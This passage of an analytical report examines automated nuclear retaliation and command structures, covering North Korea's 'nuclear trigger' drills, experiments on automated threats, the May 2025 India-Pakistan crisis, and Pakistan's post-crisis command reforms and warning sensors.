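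Even Perimeter may not have been fully automatic. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once Soviet leaders had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Lee writes that Perimeter launched a command missile that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles, but he does not mention the officer.

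A copy of Perimeter would not work for Kim, because it would wait for a nuclear explosion, while South Korea plans to kill him with conventional missiles. If a Hyunmoo-5 destroyed his bunker, the radiation sensors would detect nothing. North Korea's designers would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a lost communications link and conventional explosions in Pyongyang, both of which any large conventional war would produce.

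### How a broken link could look like a dead leader

Kim's headquarters could go silent for many reasons while he was still alive. Bombs might cut a cable or the power supply, or the enemy might jam the radio or hack the network. Kim might also stop transmitting to hide. The more he fears a decapitation strike, the more often he is likely to do this, and the harder it becomes for his officers to judge from his silence whether he is dead.

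A rough calculation shows how misleading silence could be. Suppose that on a given day of a war there is a 5 per cent chance that an attack has killed Kim, which always silences the link. If he is alive, there is a 20 per cent chance that the link fails anyway. The two kinds of silence then have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, so the chance that a silent link means a dead leader is

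0.05/(0.05 + 0.19) = 21 per cent

Suppose also that bombs have hit the capital in half of the harmless failures, and that engineers repair nine in ten of these failures within six hours. All these figures are invented.

| What the brigade commander knows | Chance that Kim is dead |
|---|---|
| The link is silent | 21% |
| The link is silent and bombs have hit the capital | 34% |
| The link has been silent for six hours | 72% |
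| It has been silent for six hours and bombs have hit the capital | 84% |

If the commander fired as soon as he had confirmed the bombing, Kim would still be alive in about two cases out of three. Waiting six hours would improve the commander's odds of being right much more than the report of bombing does, though he would still be wrong about one time in six. But the law calls for an immediate strike, and a commander who expects an attack on his own launchers may not think he has six hours.

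The system's designers have to decide whether it should wait or fire when it loses contact with Kim. If it waits, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing him or jamming his radio, but if it fires, the same jamming could start a nuclear war that neither side intended. North Korea could reduce the risk by using several independent links, since a single fault is unlikely to break them all. It could also require two units to agree that contact is lost, though both may depend on the same damaged cable.

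### The nuclear trigger

North Korea has shown more of how it would send a nuclear order while Kim is alive. On 18 and 19 March 2023, it held what state media called a drill for nuclear counterattack. According to the state media text reproduced by North Korea Leadership Watch, the drill involved managing the "nuclear strike control system", switching units to a nuclear posture, and launching a missile with a mock warhead. The missile, a KN-23, flew 800 km and reportedly exploded 800 metres above the sea.

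38 North's *North Korea “Tactical Nuke” Drill* (2023) calls the announcement the most detailed account North Korea had given of its nuclear command. The announcement described one commander in charge of all the tactical nuclear units, a system for approving launches, and a procedure for confirming that the final order was genuine. It also mentioned devices controlling the nuclear explosion, which may include coded locks. Outsiders can't verify any of this, but 38 North finds it plausible for a country with more than 40 years of missile experience and apparent access to Russian and Chinese technology.

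The system's name became public after a drill on 22 April 2024, when state media called it Haekpangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". Michigan Public (2024) reported that the drill was the system's first demonstration. The drill used the KN-25, a 600 mm rocket that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. According to the Asia Business Daily, commanders issued the "Hwasan" (volcano) alarm, the country's highest nuclear alert, then activated the command system, and crews fired rockets with mock nuclear warheads. Four launchers each fired one rocket 352 km.

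The alarm appears to move a unit from conventional fighting to nuclear readiness. A KN-25 crew might spend the first days of a war firing conventional rockets at airfields. When the alarm came, the crew would prepare nuclear rockets and wait for an order it could authenticate. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* describes this change in role as a function of the nuclear trigger. If only Kim can issue the alarm and he dies suddenly before doing so, the crew would stay in its conventional role.

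It is uncertain how new the system was. Daum's *North breaks out 'super-large' rockets for 'nuclear counterattack' drill* says North Korea completed it after the March 2023 exercise. 38 North's *North Korea Emphasizes Theater Strike Missiles in the First Third of 2024* (2024) suggests that it is probably the same control system under a new name, and that April 2024 was only the first time this rocket unit had used it.

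The word "automatic" has also caused some confusion. In March 2024, a month before the nuclear trigger drill, six KN-25 launchers fired together using an "automatic fire control system". As 38 North points out, this is normal equipment for modern artillery. It helps a crew aim and fire accurately, and plays no part in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

North Korea continued its drills and expanded its force. On 30 May 2024, it fired 18 of the rockets in one salvo. Space War's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un oversees nuclear counterattack missile test* reports that officers checked the nuclear trigger's reliability before launches on 8 May 2025. According to Davenport (2025), in *North Korea Conducts Nuclear Strike Drill*, the purpose was to verify the command and mobilisation of the nuclear missiles. *North Korean Leader Deploys 50 New Rocket Launchers* (2026) reports that North Korea unveiled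 50 new vehicles for launching nuclear-capable rockets in February 2026. Twelve launchers took part in a drill the following month, according to Janes. As launchers are added, Kim has more crews to reach and restrain.

Kim attended these drills, so they tested the system with a living leader in command. State media stressed that orders needed approval and authentication, which 38 North interprets as a message that tactical weapons stay under central control even when crews have them in the field. This is evidence against the hybrid arrangement, at least as an announced policy.

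Strong central control also makes the automatic clause harder to carry out, because an attack that destroys headquarters may destroy the launch codes too. North Korea could give crews the codes in advance, which would carry the same risks as on India's submarines. It could instead build a hidden transmitter to survive the attack and send the codes, which would be a step towards a system like Perimeter. The published accounts of the drills do not mention rehearsing either solution.

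In 2022, before these drills, 38 North argued that an automatic order limits how Kim could use his weapons. A prepared order suits a single, massive retaliatory strike, launched with little thought for what comes afterwards. Battlefield nuclear weapons are useful for limited strikes, which need commanders who can choose targets, report results and stop firing. To fight such a limited war, Kim may have to share more authority than the 2022 law allows.

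### Why announce an automatic response?

A leader may gain from saying that retaliation is automatic even if it isn't. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer with launch authority has a similar effect, because it would launch a nuclear strike even if doing so were suicidal.

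They tested this with British respondents and an imaginary 2030 crisis in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer system would launch the weapon automatically and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the computer system was switched on.

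In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public took part. Those who read about the computer put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line, at 20 per cent against 10.9 per cent. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report two further experiments with milder wording that no longer stated who would make the final decision.

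| Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 members of parliament | No (39.1% against 38.5%) | Yes, by about 9 points |

The result for the members of parliament is odd, because they became more cautious without thinking a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. They may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are guesses. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes the automated threats as both more credible and more effective, which is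 simpler than the results for the members of parliament.

The experiment supports Kim's strategy only indirectly. In the scenario, Putin's threat protects an invasion, while Kim wants to prevent an attack on himself. Kim also can't count on foreign intelligence services to confirm that his system works. But one part of the logic applies to him too, because South Korean planners might hope that North Korean officers would surrender once Kim was dead, and an automatic response would take that choice away from the officers.

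Even a doubtful claim of automatic retaliation could affect an adversary's planning. For example, planners might think there is a 40 per cent chance that North Korean officers would choose to retaliate. If they also think there is a 25 per cent chance that an automatic system exists and would work, their estimate of the total risk of retaliation rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 55 per cent. The law could cause this increase of 15 percentage points even if Kim never built the system.

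Advertising the system also has risks. In the first experiment, people who read about the computer rated an accidental Russian launch over 13 points more likely, although the difference was not significant among the members of parliament. An enemy who fears an accident may back away from a crisis or look harder for a way to disable the system before it can act. If Kim's enemies don't believe in the automatic plan, or he doubts that it would survive an attack, 38 North expects him to feel strong pressure to use his weapons before he loses them.

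## May 2025: strikes and false reports near Pakistan's nuclear command

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days, mainly with drones, missiles and artillery. On the last night, Indian missiles hit an air base in the same military cantonment as the Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan replied with conventional weapons, and a ceasefire followed that afternoon.

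### Four days of drones and missiles

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps, two of them deep inside Pakistani Punjab, and avoided military targets. Pakistan then shot down several Indian aircraft. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) finds evidence for up to four.

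Both countries used weapons they had not used against each other before. India deliberately fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, including the BrahMos, the type it had very probably launched by accident in 2022. Pakistan fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles, and both sides attacked with drones. India said Pakistan had attacked 15 places on the first night, and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* gives a figure of 36 for the following day.

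On 8 and 9 May, India used drones to attack Pakistani air defence radars. It said it had knocked out one at Lahore and destroyed another elsewhere. Air forces attack radars to protect their own aircraft, but these attacks also mattered for nuclear command because the same radars can warn a headquarters of incoming cruise missiles. By the night of 9 May, Pakistani officers may have had less warning of such missiles.

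At about 9 pm Pakistan time on 9 May, Vice President JD Vance telephoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation", after the United States received intelligence that officials called alarming but have not described. Clary suggests that they may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear stockpile. Pakistan can change its stockpile's readiness without announcing a meeting of its National Command Authority. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a report that top officials became particularly concerned after the air base strike, but Vance's call came about five hours before it.

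The table gives the main events of the last night and day in Pakistan time.

| 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| Around midnight | Indian air defences reportedly intercept a Pakistani ballistic missile near Sirsa |
| 2:09 am | A resident hears the first explosion at Nur Khan air base |
| 5:00 am | Pakistan has announced strikes on Indian air bases |
| 7:30 am | Reuters reports that the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
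| 8:00 am | Washington publishes a summary of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no meeting is scheduled |
| 3:00 pm | The two armies' heads of military operations agree a ceasefire by telephone |
| 4:30 pm | The ceasefire takes effect |

The two governments disagree about who escalated first that night. India says it was responding to Pakistani attacks, while Pakistan says it struck only after India hit its air bases.

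### The strike on Nur Khan

Nur Khan airbase is in Rawalpindi, the garrison city next to Islamabad. According to NDTV's *New satellite image shows massive damage to Pak's Nur Khan airbase*, the base houses transport, refuelling and airborne radar aircraft, and the planes that carry Pakistan's leaders. A Reuters reconstruction in BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink* puts the base just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division.

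A Pakistani official told Reuters that the attack had damaged two roofs and the hangar of a refuelling plane, which was airborne. An Indian officer said it had hit an operations command centre. The analyst Damien Symon, quoted in India TV's *Indian strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase caused more destruction than reported* (2025), later found from satellite images that the whole complex near the impact was gone. He thought the damage might extend beyond the two trucks first identified. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed in December that the strike had damaged the base and injured personnel, according to The Hitavada's *Pak’s Foreign Minister confirms India’s strikes on Nur Khan Air Base* (2025).

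India chose the target partly for its political effect. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries. One former Indian officer said the base's closeness to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities. Clary also distinguishes between striking near such a facility and trying to hit it, but says the evidence doesn't show whether Pakistan understood the difference.

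A real decapitation strike with conventional missiles could begin much like the events of May 2025. The attacker would disable the radars, hit headquarters and airfields, and try to stop the leaders from escaping. Pakistani officers could therefore have read those events either as the start of such a strike or as something more limited.

| Event | As a limited attack | As the start of a decapitation strike |
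|---|---|---|
| Two days of drone attacks on radars | India is protecting its aircraft | India is hiding the approach of its missiles |
| Explosions at Nur Khan | The base supports Pakistan's air force | Leaders might use its aircraft to escape |
| Craters in the runway at Sargodha | India wants to ground the fighters | Some of the base's F-16s may have a nuclear role |
| No missile on the Strategic Plans Division | India is not aiming at it | The next salvo has not arrived yet |
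| No Indian army massing at the border | India does not want a larger war | Killing leaders does not require an army |

An American familiar with Pakistan's nuclear programme said Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command, according to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025). Sahar Khan (2026) argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that leaders who think an enemy is targeting their command system may feel they have to escalate quickly. Waiting was the likeliest way to learn whether India was targeting Pakistan's nuclear command, but waiting is hard for leaders who believe that it is.

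Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the government had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025) reports his remark, and the essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls such figures unverified. They are physically plausible for a missile flying very low. A radar's line of sight to such a missile, in kilometres, is roughly

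d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. An antenna 20 metres up could see a missile flying at 15 metres from about 34 km away. At 900 metres a second, the missile would arrive 38 seconds later. A radar aircraft would have given more warning.

Radar can't show what kind of warhead a missile carries, and Pakistan believes the BrahMos can carry a nuclear one. Even with more warning, Pakistani officers could only have guessed at the answer to Sanaullah's question until the missile exploded.

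### The meeting that Pakistan announced and denied

The report that the National Command Authority would meet was the most open nuclear signal of the conflict. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, then told a television channel that the nuclear option was "a very distant possibility" that people should not even discuss, according to The Week. Kristensen and colleagues note that he went on to claim the meeting had never happened.

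The announcement may have been aimed mainly at Washington. The analyst Michael Kugelman told Reuters it might have been an indirect request for mediation. Clary thinks it may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, although the order of events is unclear. He also thinks Pakistani leaders probably then wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. Dar told Reuters there had been no reason for international alarm.

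The timing also suggests signalling. The report came more than five hours after the first explosion at Nur Khan, and leaders who expected missiles to kill them at any moment would probably not tell journalists they were about to meet. The timing does not show what they feared at 2:09 am or what they discussed by telephone between then and the report.

Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, argues that whether the meeting took place matters less than the fact that nuclear command had become a public issue, which left less room for error. Pakistan had sent a similar signal in 2019. If a government uses such announcements to attract mediators, others will find it harder to recognise a meeting actually called to decide on nuclear use.

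Even with American help, nearly 13 hours passed between the first explosion at Nur Khan and the agreement to stop fighting. Pakistan's head of military operations tried to call his Indian counterpart at 8:45 am, but the Indian general did not take the call, officially because he was in a meeting.

### What an automatic rule would have done

There is no public evidence that Pakistan had a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically. The table shows how such a system would have responded to the events of 10 May under each of four possible rules.

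| The system retaliates if | Result on 10 May |
|---|---|
| A missile explodes within 3 km of the Strategic Plans Division | Launch |
| The same happens after attacks on air defence radars | Launch |
| Both happen, and contact with the prime minister and army chief is lost | Apparently no launch |
| A nuclear explosion occurs | No launch |

The second rule requires more evidence than the first, but it would have produced the same result. Extra signals make a rule safer only if they have separate causes, and one Indian air campaign produced both signals.

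The third rule would probably have held, because Pakistan's leaders remained in contact. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif has said he was woken in the early hours with news of the attack, and Munir spoke to Rubio a few hours later. But this depended on which buildings and cables the missiles hit. If one had cut the main link from Rawalpindi, the third rule could have failed too.

A system that only raised the nuclear alert would have been less dangerous. But it might still have sent launchers out of their garrisons at 2:10 am, while Indian drones were overhead and Indian commanders were watching for Pakistan's response.

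### Kirana Hills

Sargodha air base lies next to the Kirana Hills, a site long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the strikes, social media users and Indian news outlets claimed that Indian missiles had hit a nuclear store there and caused a radiation leak.

Satellite images show that India cratered the runway at Sargodha and that repairs had begun by 11 May. They confirm an attack on the air base, but not on the hills. In late May, Clary found minimal evidence for the rumour, which relied on false reports of radiation and videos of unknown origin. At least one of the videos came from another conflict.

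A few months later, Kristensen and colleagues took the possibility of an explosion more seriously. Local videos suggested at least one explosion at the site, though it did not seem to have damaged anything. Pakistan's repair contracts also covered facilities at the Sargodha complex, which extends into the hills. Because both governments played the incident down, Kristensen and colleagues suggested the explosion may have been unintentional.

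India's director general of air operations, Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, said the air force was "neither aware of what is there nor did it target it". His statement would be true even if a stray missile had landed there. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that, on the information available to it, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked or released radiation, according to Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*. The agency's statement is good evidence against a leak but weak evidence against a strike, because a conventional missile that hits a hillside releases no radiation.

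The rumour was probably more dangerous outside Pakistan than inside, where officers could telephone the site. If Indian or American leaders had believed that India had hit a nuclear store, they might have put their own forces on alert, expecting Pakistan to retaliate.

### Forged documents and false statements

Fact-checkers have exposed one forgery, a supposed Pakistani government memo titled "Radiological Safety Bulletin" that reported a radiation leak in the north of the country. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* traced how Indian accounts spread it. Malashenko (2025), in a *Fact Check* for Lead Stories, found inconsistencies and spelling mistakes that pointed strongly to forgery. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, listed garbled words and a hospital that doesn't exist. The memo described a leak on 11 May and appeared on social media on 13 May,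 after the ceasefire, so it could not have affected the fighting.

Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated after the strikes of 10 May, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. This story is more alarming but has weaker support, because they rely on an online article and name no fact-checker who examined the clips. McClafferty describes other deepfakes, in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders admitted defeat. None of these accounts identifies a decision-maker who believed a fabrication or acted on one.

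False official statements had a clearer effect. Pakistan's military denied that it had attacked India with drones on the night of 7 May, so when India retaliated the next morning, the Pakistani public saw unprovoked aggression. Clary reports that some members of the elite complained that the government had not hit back the night before. At about 1:45 am on 10 May, the military's spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that had fallen on Indian territory. Clary finds no evidence for this claim. The spokesman may have been preparing a pretext for Pakistan's own missiles, or Pakistani officers may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack. If they misread the signs, Pakistan's warning system produced a false picture, without any forged material, less than an hour before real missiles arrived.

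### What each side concluded

Many Indian officials and analysts think the conflict proved that India can strike Pakistan with conventional weapons without starting a nuclear war. Modi said two days after the ceasefire that India "will not tolerate nuclear blackmail". General Anil Chauhan, then India's top military officer, told The Week that there is "a large space for conventional operations" below the nuclear threshold. India hit at least eleven military sites in one night without a nuclear response. But it avoided threatening an invasion, so it did not test the conditions for nuclear use that Kidwai had described in 2002. The result is weak evidence of how Pakistan would respond to a longer air campaign or an attack by armoured brigades.

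Pakistan's government says that its counterstrikes restored deterrence and denied India the "new normal" it wanted. In *Stability Under Pressure*, the Pakistani scholar Akhtar (2026) also rejects the idea that deterrence collapsed. Akhtar thinks India is testing how much punishment Pakistan will absorb at the lower levels of conflict. But it is hard to tell how much nuclear deterrence did to stop India, because India had said from the first day that it would stop if Pakistan did.

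Tasleem, also Pakistani, is more critical, arguing that nuclear weapons did not prevent the Indian strikes and made it harder for Pakistan to respond, since India might have mistaken any conventional missile it fired for the start of a nuclear attack. Tasleem finds signs that Pakistan's leaders have noticed these limits. When the state celebrated the first anniversary of the conflict in May 2026, its displays in Islamabad left out nuclear-capable missiles.

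Outside analysts worry that both countries have learned to take more risks. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that both believe their crises will stay below the nuclear level. McClafferty warns that India may act more boldly next time, while Pakistan may feel compelled to respond faster and harder. One interviewee said the next confrontation would begin where the last one stopped. Leaders who have told voters they won will also find it harder to do less next time.

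Clary compared the lesson India drew to surviving a round of Russian roulette and deciding that it is safe to pull the trigger again. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player survives four rounds 48 per cent of the time. Since their 1998 nuclear tests, India and Pakistan have had four major crises, in 1999, 2001-02, 2019 and 2025, without nuclear war. That would not be surprising even if each crisis had carried a one-in-six chance of nuclear war. The real risk was probably much lower, but four crises are too few to show that it was negligible.

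Pakistani officers know from the strike on Nur Khan that missiles can land a mile from their nuclear planners without a decapitation strike following, so they may react more calmly to a similar attack in the next crisis. But an enemy that meant to kill Pakistan's leaders could take advantage of that calm by making its opening strike resemble the one in May 2025.

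## After May 2025: Pakistan's new command structure and its Chinese sources of warning

In about six months after the ceasefire, Pakistan created a separate force for its conventional missiles and amended its constitution to put one army officer above all three services. These changes gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, more authority but no more warning of an attack. Some of what he knows about Indian forces may come from China.

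### A separate force for conventional missiles

According to The Week, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced the Army Rocket Force, modelled on China's Rocket Force, on 14 August 2025. The new force operates conventional rockets and missiles. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor shifted something in Pakistani nuclear command structure* (2026) explains that Pakistan wanted strike plans to come from a single point so it could decide faster in a crisis.

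General Anil Chauhan, then India's top military officer, gave The Week another explanation. Pakistan had built its missiles to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and he said its leaders had "recognised that ambiguity as a mistake". This is an opponent's interpretation, but Tasleem, a Pakistani critic, described the same problem.

Radar can't show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead, so Indian officers would have to guess from the launch site, the type of missile and the political situation. The new force makes the guess easier if it keeps its own bases and uses missiles that never carry nuclear warheads. But its launchers would leave their bases in a war, and a nuclear launcher could be hidden a few kilometres away. Even in peacetime, Kristensen and colleagues lack reliable data on whether certain Pakistani bases have conventional missions, nuclear missions or both.

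If Pakistan fired 40 missiles at Indian airfields and only one was nuclear, it would look much like the conventional ones. India's no-first-use policy would let its leaders wait for an explosion before retaliating, but its interceptor crews would have to treat every incoming missile as possibly nuclear. Indian aircraft hunting for conventional launchers might also destroy a nuclear one by mistake, and Pakistani commanders could take this for the start of a counterforce strike.

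The force could still reduce the pressure to let field commanders decide on nuclear use, because with enough conventional missiles, Pakistan could hit Indian bases and troops without using the Nasr.

### The 27th Amendment

The 27th Amendment took effect on 13 November 2025. Under Article 243 of *The Constitution of Pakistan*, as amended, the army chief is also Chief of the Defence Forces. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs from 27 November and created a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints this commander from among army officers, on the army chief's recommendation.

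Munir became the first Chief of the Defence Forces that December. The strategic post stayed empty until 24 July 2026, when Sharif promoted Lieutenant General Syed Aamer Raza to fill it (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*, 2026). Raza is a cavalry officer who had been chief of the general staff. Two retired Indian generals point out in The Quint (2026) that he has never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's strategic forces. A defender of the reform replies in The News that officers with the right training already run those organisations.

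Until August 2026, Pakistan's nuclear command law, the National Command Authority Act, still gave a seat on the Authority to the chairman of the joint chiefs, whose post had been abolished almost nine months earlier. On 20 August, the cabinet approved two bills and both houses passed them, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The opposition walked out of the National Assembly in protest. One bill updated the Authority's membership and backdated the change to 27 November 2025. The backdated change would not have helped an officer in March 2026 who needed to know whether an order had come through the lawful chain.

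| | Before November 2025 | Under the new arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise nuclear use | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | The same |
| Who oversees the Strategic Plans Division | Chairman of the joint chiefs, from any service | Chief of the Defence Forces, who is always the army chief |
| Who brings together the three services' strategic forces | Strategic Plans Division | Commander of the National Strategic Command, with the Division in a role that Pakistan has not fully explained |
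| Who has operational command of the navy and air force | Their own chiefs | Chief of the Defence Forces |
| Seats on the Authority reserved for the army | One | Two |

The last row is partly inferred from the Stimson Center's list of the Authority's members under Musharraf's 2007 ordinance. If the 2010 act kept that order, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) removes the army chief's old seat, gives him the seat of the chairman of the joint chiefs, and adds one for the strategic commander. The Authority would still have four officers and five civilians, including the prime minister. The army's gain is also smaller than it looks, because 15 of the 18 chairmen were army officers, by ThePrint's count.

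The larger change is in job security. A simple majority of the National Assembly can remove a prime minister, but a field marshal keeps his rank for life unless parliament removes him through the procedure for impeaching a president, which needs a two-thirds majority. The strategic commander serves three years and needs the army chief's recommendation for another term. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) bars court challenges to the commander's appointment.

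The second August bill, the *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (National Assembly of Pakistan, 2026), gives Munir operational command of the armed forces and lets him retire or discharge most officers. It exempts those appointed under Article 243, including the strategic commander and the navy and air chiefs. The exemption does not appear to cover the head of the Strategic Plans Division. The bill also overrides any conflicting law, which could matter if Munir and the National Command Authority disagreed about who commands a nuclear unit.

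### Faster decisions or fewer checks

Supporters present the reform as a way to run a war from one headquarters. An article in South Asian Voices argues that it integrates conventional and nuclear forces more closely and focuses them on India. This could help in a conflict like that of May 2025, when drones, aircraft and missiles were all in use and one service's strike could be mistaken for the start of a larger attack. An Asia Times article maintains that nuclear control has not changed, because the prime minister still chairs the Authority and the Strategic Plans Division is still its secretariat.

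The reform would save little time in a surprise attack, because the Authority would still have to assemble nine members. The published changes also do not clearly shorten the chain of command, because they add a four-star commander near the top of a chain that already included the Strategic Plans Division and the services' own strategic commands. Planning is more likely to speed up, because Munir can now settle disputes between the services before a crisis.

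Critics worry about who could object to a bad decision. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says Munir will have full command of the Strategic Plans Division. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, describes the old chairmanship as largely ceremonial but also a source of balance between the services. That balance may have mattered more in nuclear affairs, because the Strategic Plans Division answered to the chairman. If Munir believed an ambiguous warning, the officer best placed to question it would now be someone he had recommended for the job.

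The amendment mostly wrote into law the imbalance that already existed between Pakistan's generals and its civilian leaders, which makes it harder for a future prime minister to reverse. Khan and Arceneaux both concluded, years before the amendment, that the generals held the real authority. In DW, Ahmed Bilal Mehboob, who heads a Pakistani institute that studies parliament, says Munir's role has grown within the military and not necessarily in civilian affairs.

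Putting so much authority in one office also makes that office a better target. A second article in South Asian Voices warns that this concentration makes the command system more vulnerable in a crisis. Under the army act, for example, the government can authorise a vice or deputy army chief to use the army chief's powers, but only in writing and on the army chief's recommendation. If a missile killed Munir before he had made that recommendation, the prime minister would have to advise the president to appoint a new chief. The Authority would keep the power to authorise nuclear use, but until the appointment it would have to decide without its most powerful military member.

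An April article in ThePrint argues that army dominance could give battlefield commanders more freedom to use nuclear weapons. The published laws suggest the opposite, since they move power up to Munir and do not mention field commanders. The article also says that the National Strategic Command has taken over from the National Command Authority. The August bill does not support this, because it gives the strategic commander a seat on the Authority.

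The August amendment does not change the chairman's power to delegate, which Khan noted in the 2010 act. As chairman, Sharif could therefore give Munir or Raza launch authority in advance. There is no public evidence that he has done so, or that either of them has passed such authority further down.

### What Pakistan can see

Pakistan's government justified the Defence Forces bill partly by claiming that its forces had "real-time situational awareness" in May 2025. That may be true of aircraft and troops, but Pakistan's known sensors would give much less warning of a missile.

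| Source | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ground radars, American and Chinese | Aircraft, and low cruise missiles at short distances | In service |
| Swedish Saab 2000 radar aircraft | Low aircraft and cruise missiles much farther away | In service, but few |
| Pakistan's own imaging satellites | Bases, ships and vehicles on occasional passes | In orbit |
| Chinese imaging satellites | The same, much more often | Available if China or a Chinese company shares the images |
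| BeiDou, China's navigation system | The position of Pakistan's own forces and weapons | In use |
| Chinese KJ-500 radar aircraft | Low aircraft and cruise missiles | Offered in June 2025 |
| Chinese HQ-19 missile defence | Ballistic missiles in flight | Offered in June 2025 |
| Infrared satellites | The heat of a missile launch | Pakistan has none; China does |

Radar aircraft make the largest difference against cruise missiles. In the earlier Nur Khan example, a ground radar gave 38 seconds of warning of a low-flying missile. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 7,500 metres could detect that missile from about 370 km away, increasing the warning to nearly seven minutes.

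A surveillance aircraft can give warning only if it is in the air with its sensors pointed in the right direction. Keeping one up all day takes three or four, because the others are refuelling or under repair. They are also obvious targets. India's air chief, A.P. Singh, said in August 2025 that his forces had shot down a large Pakistani surveillance aircraft from about 300 km away. Pakistan denied losing any aircraft.

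Ground radars can detect ballistic missiles from far away because the missiles climb so high. India bought its Green Pine radars for this purpose, but Pakistan is not known to have an equivalent. The HQ-19 could help fill the gap, because it has to track ballistic missiles in order to intercept them.

The Pakistani government said in June 2025 that China had offered it the HQ-19, the KJ-500 and 40 stealth fighters. It announced no contract or delivery date, and Defence Minister Khawaja Asif soon played down the reports about the fighters. Without a confirmed delivery, neither the HQ-19 nor the KJ-500 can count as part of Pakistan's warning network in 2026.

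BeiDou, which often appears in lists of Chinese intelligence support, is a navigation system. It helps a Pakistani missile find its target and a launcher crew find its position, but it can't detect an Indian missile.

### Photographs and launch warnings

Claims that China provides Pakistan with "satellite intelligence" can refer to very different things, one of which is imagery from satellites in low orbit. Such a satellite soon passes out of view of its target. If ten of them each covered an Indian missile base for two minutes, twice a day, and their passes never overlapped, the base would be in view for 40 minutes, or about 3 per cent of the day. With 100 satellites, the figure would be about 28 per cent. Someone would then have to download and interpret the images.

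These pictures are useful for warning over hours or days. They can show that missile trucks have left a garrison, aircraft have moved to other airfields, or a submarine has sailed. They are very unlikely to catch a missile in the minutes after launch.

An infrared warning satellite about 35,800 km up watches the same region continuously for the heat of rocket engines. Its signal reaches the ground in about an eighth of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from processing and from people. Cruise missiles such as the BrahMos are much harder to detect this way than ballistic missiles, because they produce a strong rocket flame only briefly and then fly low.

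China has infrared satellites of this kind, and their warning of a launch would help protect its nuclear arsenal from a surprise attack. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the arsenal has grown to about 600 warheads. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military says the satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a Chinese command centre within three to four minutes.

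There is no public evidence that China passes launch warnings to Pakistan the way the United States has long done for allies such as Japan and Israel.

### Claims of live Chinese intelligence

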